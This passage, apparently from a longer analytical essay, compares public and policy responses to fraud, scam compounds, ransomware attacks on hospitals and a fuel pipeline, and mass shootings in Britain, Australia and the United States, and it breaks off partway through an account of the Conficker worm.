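Some fraud victims kill themselves. Dennis Jones, an 82-year-old retired American, became friends online with a woman called Jessie, who persuaded him to invest his life savings with her and then vanished. He then killed himself. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) opened their report on fraud with his case and that of a school district tricked into wiring $3.2 million. Britain's fraud reporting centre used to handle about 300 calls a year from people its staff judged to be at risk of suicide. Neither country seems to keep an official count of suicides that follow fraud, so such a death usually becomes known only if the family talks about it.

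### Few police for the most common crime

In March 2021 the police forces of England and Wales had 866 economic crime officers, or 0.64 percent of their workforce, to deal with 42 percent of crime. Skidmore (2025) uses these figures in *A ‘victimless crime’?*, a report for the Police Foundation think tank, to argue for reorganising fraud policing. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because the 0.64 percent leaves out the time of general investigators, who handled most or all fraud cases in 22 of the 32 forces that answered a survey. Few people would also want police to allocate officers by the number of crimes alone, since a £50 card fraud needs less attention than a stabbing.

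Even so, the police investigate very little fraud. Victims report fewer than a third of cases, and the authorities judge only 3.5 percent of those suitable for investigation, or about one in 90 of all frauds. In one recent year, 3,641 fraud cases led to a charge, according to Police Professional's *New report calls for overhaul of fraud policing*. With about 4.1 million frauds a year, that is about one charge for every 1,100 frauds, though a single case can cover many frauds.

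Becker's theory implies that longer sentences will do little to deter people who face odds like these. If every charge led to five years in prison, the average punishment per fraud would still be less than two days:

5 × 365 ÷ 1,100 = 1.7 days

Prosecutions have also declined, to 42 percent below their long-term median in 2024/25, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Making the most of police reform to tackle money laundering* (2026). The report cites a police saying that crimes lose priority if they do not "bang, bleed or shout". The British government has promised over £250 million for its fraud strategy between 2026 and 2029, or about £83 million a year, while fraud costs individuals and businesses an estimated £14.4 billion a year. In the United States, at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, mostly independently of one another, according to the Government Accountability Office's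 *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026).

### Refunds, shame and distance

Refunds remove much of the pressure for a stronger response. Victims of bank and credit account fraud in England and Wales get all their money back in 85 percent of cases. American law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50 since 1970, and card companies usually waive even that. The bank or shop covers the loss and passes it on to its customers through its prices, where they don't see it as a separate charge.

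Victims of investment and romance scams are less likely to get a refund, and many are ashamed. The national survey recorded shame, embarrassment or self-blame in only 13 percent of frauds, but it includes frauds that involve only a stolen card number. In two police regions in England and Wales, 40 percent of people who had reported a fraud felt guilt and shame, according to Skidmore. A man who lost his savings to a romance scam would have to explain to strangers how he was fooled if he wanted to campaign, and he could expect some of them to blame him.

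More than two thirds of frauds against British victims have an international element. In the United States, the FTC has brought about 150 cross-border cases in two decades. It says it has brought so few because collecting evidence abroad may require hiring local lawyers and asking a foreign court for help, which the court can refuse, and because many countries will not enforce an American civil penalty. The agency has therefore turned to companies it can act against. In 2025 the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations that it had let fake technical support businesses in Cyprus charge American bank cards.

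### The best amount of fraud

Payment companies choose to stop less fraud than they could because any check strict enough to stop all of it would also turn away many honest customers. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who had worked at the payments company Stripe, explained this in "The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero" (2022).

Suppose a shop makes £10 profit on a £100 order, and loses the £90 it paid for the goods if the buyer is a fraudster. It receives 20 orders that look slightly suspicious, one of which is fraudulent. If it accepts them all, it makes £190 from the honest buyers and loses £90 to the fraudster, leaving £100. If it refuses them all, it makes nothing. The shop gains by refusing such orders only when more than one in ten is fraudulent.

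This is Becker's optimal amount of crime, calculated by a business. The calculation is sound when the business bears the loss, but a business will tolerate too much fraud when somebody else bears it. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents in which Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta barred advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. The company called the revenue estimate rough and too broad. But if the true figure was even half that, Meta was earning billions of dollars from these advertisements while other people bore the losses.

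In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Ross Anderson and colleagues found a different imbalance. Payment fraud cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, while crimes that exist only because of computers earned criminals tens of cents per citizen. Defending against the systems behind both kinds of crime cost tens of dollars more. They concluded that it would make economic sense to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. Their 2012 study estimated that Britain spent almost $1 billion a year on protection and cleanup, and $15 million on policing cybercrime.

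An arrest protects everyone the criminal might have attacked, so each company has good reason to buy a firewall and leave the arrest to someone else. Anderson and colleagues' argument for pursuing criminals is strongest for those who run services that many gangs share, because one arrest can disrupt all of those gangs. The argument depends on those people living where the police can reach them.

### Making companies pay

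Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked by criminals into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the victim authorises the payment. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Criminals need accounts to receive the money, and paying half gives the firms that provide those accounts more reason to look for them.

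In the first 18 months, victims got back 88 percent of the money lost in eligible cases, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). In an evaluation commissioned by the regulator, Frontier Economics estimated that the rule had reduced losses through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, by around 21 percent, or £73 million a year (*Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*). The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most, as one would expect if the cost of refunds had made them more careful.

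The banks' trade association disputes that the rule is stopping fraud. Its figures show that losses from transfers victims were tricked into making rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Frontier Economics covered only one payment system. It also dated each scam by when it happened and collected its data in December 2025, so it missed long-running scams that victims had not yet reported.

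Much of the money lost also seems to fall outside the scheme. If £316 million was 88 percent of eligible losses over 18 months, those losses came to about £240 million a year, well under half of the total for 2025. The rule does not cover transfers abroad, or money that victims first move to an account of their own to buy cryptocurrency. The evaluation is therefore reasonable evidence that, in the short term, compulsory refunds reduce the fraud they cover, but it does not rule out that some criminals switched to payments the rule excludes.

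The evaluation of the UK's reimbursement policy found no significant sign that people stopped being careful because they were sure of a refund, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). Some critics had expected that they would.

Australia and Singapore attach repayment to fault. Both of their schemes also reach beyond the banks.

| | When a scam victim gets money back | Who pays |
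|---|---|---|
| Britain | In most eligible cases, unless the victim was grossly careless | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each |
| Australia | When a regulated company failed in its duties against scams | The company at fault, which may be a bank, a phone company or an online platform |
| Singapore | When a company failed in a listed duty, and only for certain phishing scams | The bank if it failed, otherwise the phone company |

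Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, with fines of around A$50 million or more for serious breaches. Its duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it. Reported losses fell by 26 percent in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, after the government set up a centre in 2023 to coordinate banks, phone companies and police. Evidently, losses can be reduced without compulsory refunds.

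Singapore's scheme began in December 2024. A separate law, in force since July 2025, covers victims who trust the scammer more than the police, and lets officers order banks to block a person's transfers for 30 days at a time, even if the person objects. Singapore has also made caning compulsory for convicted scammers. Losses reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024, about S$180 per resident. They were 12.6 percent lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the blocking law and compulsory caning came too late to explain that fall.

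None of these countries has come close to ending fraud. Compulsory reimbursement, like card refunds, passes much of the cost to all customers and may make fraud easier to live with. But it also moves the loss from people who could do little to prevent it to companies that can delay a payment or close an account. The British results suggest that companies do more to prevent fraud when they bear the loss.

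Banks now want online platforms to share the cost of fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on the largest platforms, where many scams begin. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on rules that would make a platform compensate banks if it knew about a fraudulent advertisement or post and failed to remove it.

### The scam compounds

Many of the largest frauds come from compounds in Southeast Asia, mainly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. There may be as many as 150 of them, holding up to 300,000 trafficked workers, according to the House Financial Services Committee. Recruiters offer these people ordinary jobs, and guards then force them to defraud strangers. Governments can easily find the compounds, which are clusters of large buildings that need electricity and fast internet. Most have lasted because militias or officials protected them.

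Action against the compounds increased sharply in 2025, and it sometimes followed harm to a particular person. In January a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, flew to Thailand for what he thought was a film job, disappeared, and was found in a compound in Myanmar. His case frightened Chinese tourists away from Thailand. The next month Thailand cut off power, fuel and internet to several border towns in Myanmar, and militias there released about 7,000 people. In August, captors in Cambodia tortured a South Korean student to death. After the death caused an outcry in October, South Korea banned travel to parts of Cambodia and flew home 64 citizens whom Cambodian police had detained, many of them as suspects.

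That same month the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite internet kits near suspected compounds in Myanmar. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. China also executed 11 members of a family-run gang that month for operating compounds in northern Myanmar.

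These measures are more forceful than any that governments had previously tried against fraud, but so far it is doubtful whether they reduce it. The Home Office describes compounds that move elsewhere in the country or abroad to escape a crackdown, and reports similar operations in South America and on the Isle of Man. Losses reported to the FBI still rose in 2025, although the largest actions came late that year. The FBI had more success by warning victims directly. It contacts people who appear to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam, and estimates that this has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

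### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware attackers usually encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the data first and threaten to publish it. The FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware in 2025, with reported losses of $32 million. This figure greatly understates the damage because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount at all. One British company put the cost of a single attack in 2024 at £32.7 million.

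A hospital hit by ransomware may lose access to patients' records, test results and scans. Staff go back to paper, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay examined whether people die as a result. They compiled a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

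McGlave and colleagues studied patients who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, and compared changes in their death rates with changes at hospitals that had not been attacked. They chose these patients because the attack could not have influenced who they were. It does affect who is admitted afterwards, because ambulances turn away and surgeons postpone operations, so a simple comparison of death rates before and after an attack would be misleading.

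About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay, compared with about 4 in 100 of those in a hospital during a ransomware attack. McGlave and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks led to the deaths of between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over six years. That is seven to eleven a year, close to Mueller and Stewart's average for annual deaths from terrorism in the United States from 2002 to 2016. The estimate is based on a fairly small number of attacks, but it leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed because an ambulance had to drive further.

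Ransomware attacks on hospitals also strain neighbouring hospitals. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego near hospitals that ransomware had disabled in May 2021. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 percent, and confirmed strokes, which need urgent treatment, rose from 22 to 47.

Nobody can identify the 42 to 67 patients, because all were ill enough to be in hospital and some in the same condition would have died anyway. German prosecutors faced this difficulty in 2020, when a 78-year-old woman died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to divert to another city. They considered charging the hackers with negligent homicide, but concluded that she would probably have died even without the delay.

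A death in London is easier to connect to an attack. On June 3, 2024, a gang called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that carried out blood tests for several large London hospitals. Synnovis estimated its costs at £32.7 million, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures. Hospitals could not match blood types as quickly as usual, so the National Health Service (NHS) appealed for donors with type O blood, which is safe for most patients. In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

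The confirmation came a year after the Synnovis attack, and the hospital did not name the patient. The news covered the confirmation for a day or two, and no emergency measures followed. Ministers did cite the attack in support of a cyber security bill, introduced in November 2025, that would regulate important suppliers to public services. Qilin kept operating, and in 2025 it was the second most reported ransomware in complaints to the FBI.

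### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

On May 7, 2021, a gang called DarkSide attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it five days later. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, thousands of petrol stations ran dry, and the average price of petrol rose above $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. No one is known to have died as a result.

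Within days, the American government relaxed limits on how long fuel lorry drivers could work in 17 states and the capital. On May 12 President Biden signed an order on cyber security, and later that month the TSA, which regulates pipelines as well as airport checkpoints, issued the first compulsory cyber security rules for pipeline companies. The Justice Department told prosecutors to coordinate ransomware cases centrally, as they did with terrorism. By June 7 the FBI had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid. Biden raised ransomware with President Putin at their summit on June 16, because many of the gangs worked from Russia.

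Some of this was under way before the Colonial attack. The Justice Department had created a ransomware task force in April, and officials had been drafting Biden's order since they discovered that Russian spies had broken into government networks through SolarWinds software. The pipeline rules, however, were clearly a response to Colonial.

The harm done does not easily explain why the fuel shutdown drew a stronger reaction than attacks on hospitals. Ransomware had probably killed dozens of American patients by then. But millions of people experienced the fuel shortage at once and knew its cause, whereas the hospital deaths appeared only in a statistical study two years later. The shutdown also made it easy to imagine a worse attack, such as one that stopped fuel or electricity for weeks.

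The American effort lasted longer than a panic would have, though it did not suppress ransomware. In 2022 the FBI secretly entered the network of a gang called Hive and gave its victims the keys to unlock their files, saving them about $130 million in ransoms. British and American police seized the servers of another gang, LockBit, in February 2024, but its software was still among the ten ransomware variants most reported to the FBI in 2025. DarkSide closed soon after the pipeline attack, and the FBI later linked people who had worked for it to a new gang, BlackCat. In February 2024 BlackCat's ransomware disabled Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, and the company's owner paid a ransom of $22 million.

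### Banning ransom payments

An organisation that pays a ransom may save itself a lot of money, but it also funds the next attack on somebody else. A government ban on payments could stop this if attackers believed that victims would obey it. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies, including the NHS and local councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. Other companies would have to notify the government before paying. Almost three quarters of respondents to a public consultation had supported the ban. The ban needs legislation, and the announcement set no date.

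Opponents worry that gangs will attack companies outside the ban, or that desperate victims will pay in secret. The hardest case is a hospital whose managers believe that paying would restore their systems and save lives. A ban would require them to put future patients ahead of current ones. That sacrifice may be smaller than it seems, because paying often does not bring a quick recovery. Colonial paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool that was so slow that the company kept restoring its systems from its own backups.

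## Mass shootings in the United States, Britain and Australia

Mass shootings show that the nature of a harm does not settle how societies respond to it, even among rich democracies. A gunman who opens fire in a school causes much the same harm in any country. People can name the dead, the police usually know the killer within hours, and few crimes cause more dread. Yet Britain and Australia each banned whole classes of guns after a massacre in 1996, while the United States Congress has struggled to agree on much smaller changes.

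The American death toll depends on what counts as a mass shooting. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* gives 23 deaths in 2024 under the FBI's definition, which covers attempts to kill people in a populated area. It gives 510 under the definition used by the Gun Violence Archive, a database that counts every incident in which at least four people are shot. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counts only public attacks on victims chosen at random or for their symbolic value, and excludes gang violence and terrorism. It found 20 such attacks in 2025, which killed 36 people. The Archive counted at least 407 mass shootings that year, down from 502 in 2024, according to Newswav's *Over 40,000 shot in US in 2025, gun violence archive reports*.

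Even 510 deaths would be about 3 percent of the country's 15,364 gun homicides in 2024, and another 27,593 Americans killed themselves with guns. But Peterson and Densley (2026) estimate in *Trends and Recommendations* that the United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people, has 16 to 26 percent of its public mass shootings.

### Britain after Dunblane

On March 13, 1996, Thomas Hamilton shot dead 16 pupils and their teacher at the primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, and then killed himself. He owned his four handguns legally. Local people started the Snowdrop Petition for a ban on private handguns, and more than 700,000 people signed it.

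Lord Cullen, the judge who led the official inquiry, preferred that owners disable their handguns when not using them, with a ban on individual possession of multi-shot handguns only if that proved impracticable. John Major's Conservative government went further, and in February 1997 Parliament banned handguns above .22 calibre. Labour won the election that May and extended the ban to smaller pistols in November. Owners handed in about 162,000 handguns and received compensation.

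Target shooters and gun dealers opposed the ban, as did the Conservative majority on the House of Commons committee that examined it. But only about 57,000 people, or roughly one Briton in 1,000, held handgun certificates, and most used their handguns for sport.

Britain banned most semi-automatic rifles in 1988, after a man killed 16 people in Hungerford, but let farmers and sportsmen keep their shotguns and other rifles. In 2010 a taxi driver in Cumbria killed 12 people with such weapons, and the government left the law largely as it was. Its willingness to ban a type of gun after a massacre seems to depend partly on who usually uses it.

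### Australia after Port Arthur

On April 28, 1996, a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. The federal, state and territory governments agreed on new national rules within 12 days, according to *Gun violence in Australia, 2002–2016*. The National Firearms Agreement banned semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns for most owners. Anyone who wanted another kind of gun had to register it and give a genuine reason for owning it, and self-defence did not count as one.

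Within a year, Australia's governments had bought and destroyed 659,940 guns. Taxpayers paid for the buyback through a temporary rise in the income levy that funds public health care. The buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns and nearly halved the number of gun-owning households, according to *The Australian Gun Buyback Program and Rate of Suicide by Firearm* (Linden and Yarnold, 2018).

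Some Australian states had already tightened their gun laws after shootings in Melbourne and Sydney in the 1980s and early 1990s (*Mass shootings and firearm control*, 2020). But the federal government controlled only gun imports, so each state had to pass its own law. John Howard, the conservative prime minister, had been in office for eight weeks. He threatened to hold a referendum to give the federal government power over guns if the states refused.

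Howard's coalition depended on rural seats where many people owned guns, and he wore a bulletproof vest to address one hostile crowd. Ted Drane, a leader of the sporting shooters, founded a party to fight the law, with little success. Two years later One Nation, a populist party that opposed the new rules, won 11 seats in Queensland's parliament, though its voters had other grievances too. The Labor opposition had supported Howard, so gun owners who wanted the law repealed could not turn to the other large party.

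### What the Australian law achieved

The law's defenders usually begin with mass shootings. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 from 1979 to 1996 in which at least five victims died, and none from 1997 to 2013, as Brown, in *Impact of gun law reforms on rates of homicide, suicide*, reports. Suppose such shootings happen independently and at a steady rate. Then one can work out how likely a gap of that length would have been without any change:

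Expected number in 17 years: 13 ÷ 18 × 17 = 12.3

Chance of none: e^(−12.3), or about 1 in 200,000

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even allowing for the way shootings cluster because killers imitate one another. But something other than the law may have changed. New Zealand also went two decades without a massacre after 1997, although it had not banned the same guns. Then in March 2019 an Australian living there killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He had bought semi-automatic rifles that he could not easily have obtained legally at home. This suggests that Australia's law made a difference, but it is only one case. Australia's own run without a massacre ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family and himself.

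Researchers disagree more about the effect of Australia's gun law on gun deaths outside mass shootings, mainly because these were already falling. Chapman and colleagues found that total gun deaths fell by an average of 3 percent a year before the law and 4.9 percent a year afterwards, and that people did not seem to switch to other methods of suicide or homicide. Estimates of the law's effect differ because researchers use different methods to estimate how many gun deaths there would have been without it.

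According to Linden and Yarnold, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill attributed a drop of almost 80 percent in the firearm suicide rate to Australia's gun buyback. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, also found an effect on firearm suicide, but none on firearm homicide or accidents. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, looked for a sudden change in the long-run pattern and found little sign of one for either homicide or suicide. But their method can miss a gradual effect, and the buyback took a year.

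A later study, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, compared Australia with a mix of 28 other countries weighted to resemble it. It reports that homicide fell after the buyback relative to this comparison but suicide did not, which is nearly the reverse of Baker and McPhedran's result.

In *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), Stuart Gilmour and colleagues compared gun deaths with deaths by other means, reasoning that better mental health care, for example, should reduce both. They found no additional effect on gun deaths that they could attribute to the agreement. But they gave more credit to earlier gun laws, from 1991, and urged the United States to pass a broader set of measures, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

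*The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, by Ramchand and Saunders, reviewed this literature and judged the strongest evidence consistent with the law having reduced mass shootings, firearm suicides and killings of women. That judgment seems fair, and the evidence is best for mass shootings, which the law was meant to stop. Australian governments kept the law throughout these disputes and the years when massacres were rare.

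### The response to Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. They used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new national gun buyback five days later, and his government then passed laws to fund it, tighten licence checks and act against hate.

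The Bondi killings showed how far the 1996 system had weakened. Earlier in 2025, Campbell, Predavec and Grundy had reported in *Australian gun control* that Australians owned more guns than ever and that the country still lacked a national gun register. The population had grown by about half since 1996, so there were probably fewer guns per person, but the old rules did not stop one licence holder from building up a large collection.

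The buyback has gone more slowly than the first one. New South Wales, where the attack happened, opened its scheme on November 2, 2026 (The Point, *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback*, 2026). It pays up to A$1,000 for each gun above a new limit of four per owner (The Straits Times, *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*, 2026). The Australian Capital Territory, which has 23,000 guns, agreed in August to take part (CNA, *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*, 2026).

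Other governments resisted. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of America's National Rifle Association, quotes the Northern Territory's attorney general as saying that many residents used guns as a practical tool for work. Albanese, like Howard, needed the support of the states and territories, but they were less united this time. Still, a single attack led Australia's most populous state to change its law and prompted another buyback.

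### Sandy Hook and the Senate

On December 14, 2012, a 20-year-old man killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama asked Congress to ban many semi-automatic rifles and to require background checks on more gun sales. In April 2013, the Senate rejected the ban, with 40 votes in favor. A narrower plan from Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported such checks. The plan got 54 votes to 46, and failed because it needed 60.

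Opponents pointed out that the plan would not have stopped the Sandy Hook killer, who used guns his mother had bought legally. But its supporters also hoped to reduce ordinary gun crime.

Nine years later Congress did pass a law. In May 2022 a gunman killed 10 people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and another killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month after Uvalde, President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which 15 Republican senators had voted for. The Act requires more thorough checks on buyers under 21, keeps guns from more people convicted of domestic violence, and helps states pay for "red flag" procedures, in which a judge can order a dangerous person's guns to be temporarily removed. It also pays for mental health care and school security. It was the most important federal gun law in almost three decades, though it banned no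 type of gun.

### How shootings change state laws

State legislatures have done much more. New York tightened its gun laws a month after Sandy Hook, and Connecticut did so within four months. But other states have responded to shootings by making guns easier to buy or carry.

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin measured how state legislatures respond to mass shootings and to other gun homicides in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They collected more than 20,000 gun bills introduced from 1989 to 2014 and compared states after a mass shooting with other states at the same time. A mass shooting led to 15 percent more gun bills in that state over the next year. Per death, mass shootings had about 80 times as much effect on the number of bills as other gun homicides.

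The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Luca and colleagues found that the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting under Republican control, with no significant change under Democratic control. A Republican legislator who believes an armed bystander could have stopped the killer may see a looser law as the obvious remedy, so these laws need not reflect indifference to the deaths.

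The data end in 2014, and campaigners for stricter laws have since become better organised. After a former pupil killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state's Republican legislature took three weeks to raise the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and create a red flag procedure. A ban on assault weapons, a loose term for military-style semi-automatic guns, took effect in Rhode Island in July 2026, and Virginia has enacted a similar one, according to the campaign site Smoking Gun's *New report assault weapons lead to surge in mass shooting victims*. However, more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions by the time UCLA Anderson Review reported on the study by Luca and colleagues.

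### Why American law changes so little

The US constitution rules out some of the measures Britain took. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects a person's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. In 2022 the Court ruled that gun restrictions must also fit the country's historical tradition, which makes it harder to predict which laws will survive. But the constitution does not explain the Senate vote of 2013, since *Heller* described conditions on commercial gun sales as presumptively lawful. It also did not stop Congress from banning many semi-automatic rifles in 1994, though Congress let that ban lapse ten years later.

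A ban would also affect far more people in the United States, where about a third of adults own a gun. In a 2023 Pew survey, 72 percent of owners gave protection as a major reason for having one. Someone who keeps a pistol in case of burglars will see a ban as a threat to the family's safety, whereas most British handgun owners stood to lose a sport. Americans also own roughly 400 million guns. Buying back a fifth of them, the share Australia bought back, would mean buying about 80 million guns, which would cost $40 billion at $500 each.

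The NRA turned many of these owners into a political force. Like the airlines that resisted passenger screening and the carmakers that fought speed governors, it opposed rules that would burden the people it served, but it could also mobilise millions of voters. It gave members magazines, training and insurance, the kind of private rewards that Olson thought a large group would need. Politicians had good reason to fear that gun owners would vote against them, and less reason to fear supporters of gun control. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that a mass shooting cost Republicans 1.7 percentage points of the vote in the county where it happened, too little to matter in a safe seat.

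However, the NRA's power is easy to exaggerate. A financial scandal badly weakened it after 2019, and Congress passed the 2022 Act despite its opposition, but no British-style restrictions followed.

Another explanation, from political science, is that countries change their laws less often when many bodies can block a change. George Tsebelis calls these bodies veto players. An American gun bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president's approval, and courts can then strike it down. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law. New Zealand's parliament, which has only one chamber, banned most semi-automatic guns less than four weeks after the Christchurch attack, with one vote against.

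The Manchin-Toomey plan would have passed the Senate if a simple majority had been enough, although the Republican House might still have stopped it. The states that acted quickly after Sandy Hook also faced far fewer obstacles than Congress did. Australia in 1996 fits this pattern less well, because eight state and territory governments had to agree and all of them did. The power to block a law matters only when somebody wants to use it. In America, gun owners and their representatives often do, and the Senate's rules allow them to block a law without a majority.

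Many opponents also doubt that the proposed laws would work. NRA-ILA quotes a review by RAND, a research organisation, which found the evidence on how bans on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines affect homicide "inconclusive". The studies therefore do not settle the question, and NRA-ILA is wrong to treat the finding as a sign that the bans fail. Still, rifles of all kinds were used in only 3 percent of the gun murders that the FBI analysed for 2024, so even a very effective ban on assault weapons could not prevent most murders. It might do more to prevent the worst massacres. According to Smoking Gun, the ten mass shootings with the most casualties since 2016 all involved both an assault weapon and a high-capacity magazine.

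Evidence for some other laws has improved. RAND (2026) reviewed 207 studies and became more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. One of its researchers told the publication Governing that, for mass public shootings, an earlier edition of the review had found only limited evidence, and for only one policy, a ban on high-capacity magazines. But Britain and Australia had no better evidence when they acted in 1996, so doubt about whether such laws work cannot alone explain why the United States did not act.

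Many Americans want stricter gun laws in response to mass shootings but cannot get them through Congress. Many others hate the killings just as much but think the proposed laws would disarm the wrong people, and want armed guards or better mental health care instead. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* found that experts who favoured different laws mostly shared the same aims and disagreed about what the laws would do. National policy still looks a lot like toleration, because institutions expect the next shooting and prepare for it, but this policy is the result of a deadlock, and few Americans would say they had chosen it.

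### Guards and drills in schools

Schools do much of the preparation for shootings in the United States. More than nine in ten public schools hold lockdown drills, in which pupils practise hiding silently behind a locked door. About six in ten have a guard or police officer on site at least once a week. Insurers sell schools policies that cover the costs of a shooting.

There is little evidence that armed guards prevent deaths. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found no adequate studies of arming school staff. The following year Peterson, Densley and Gina Erickson examined 133 school shootings and attempted shootings from 1980 to 2019. After adjusting for differences in schools and weapons, they found that the death rate was nearly three times as high where an armed guard was present. This does not prove that guards increase deaths,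 because schools that expected trouble may have been more likely to hire them and the data omit any attacks that guards deterred, but it does count against relying on them. At Uvalde, 376 officers came to the school, and they took 77 minutes to confront the gunman.

Active-shooter drills may also do harm. Mai ElSherief and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from 114 school communities before and after drills, and found that signs of depression, stress and anxiety rose by around 40 percent over the following three months. Posts are a rough measure of mental health, but some of the drills included simulated gunfire, which schools don't need in order to practise locking a door.

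## The Conficker worm

Unlike hijackings, frauds and mass shootings, which somebody has to carry out each time, the Conficker worm needed people only at the beginning. The worm kept infecting computers for years after its operators had lost control of most of the infected machines and given up.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, often without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Criminals use worms to build botnets like Storm, the network that sent pharmacy spam. If the operators disappear, their instructions stop, but the worm can keep spreading.

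### The spread and the alarm

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an urgent update to fix a flaw in Windows. Conficker appeared four weeks later and spread to computers whose owners had not installed the update. About 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the update in January 2009, partly because many people with pirated copies of Windows avoided Microsoft's updates.

At its height, Conficker was probably on 5 million to 15 million computers. The range is wide because researchers had to count internet addresses instead of computers. One computer may use several addresses in a week, while a whole office may share one.

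The worm disrupted some large organisations, though nobody seems to have traced a death to it. The French navy had to isolate its network, which grounded aircraft at several bases because crews could not download their flight plans. Conficker infected more than 800 hospital computers in Sheffield and cost Manchester's city council an estimated £1.5 million.

Experts worried more about what the operators might do next, because nobody knew what the botnet was for. In March 2009 Phillip Porras of SRI International, a research institute that had analysed the worm, told the *New York Times* that in the worst case it could "disrupt not just countries, but the Internet itself".

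Researchers had found that on April 1 the newest version would start looking for instructions in a different way, and the press treated that date as a deadline. The television programme *60 Minutes* ran a segment on the threat. The specialists fighting the worm did not expect a catastrophe that day and gave reporters material explaining why, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. April 1 passed without incident.

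### Cutting off the operators

Every day the infected computers checked a new list of web addresses for instructions. The operators needed to register only one address on the list to reach their botnet, so anyone who wanted to stop them had to block or register every address first. Researchers soon worked out how to predict the lists.

A security company had tried the same method against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, in 2008. The company kept the operators out for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford the registrations. The campaign against Conficker had much wider support. Microsoft, antivirus companies and university researchers worked with the registries, which administer web addresses with a particular ending. Just three companies ran the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, waived its fees. The participants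 announced their alliance on February 12, 2009, and became known as the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's creators.

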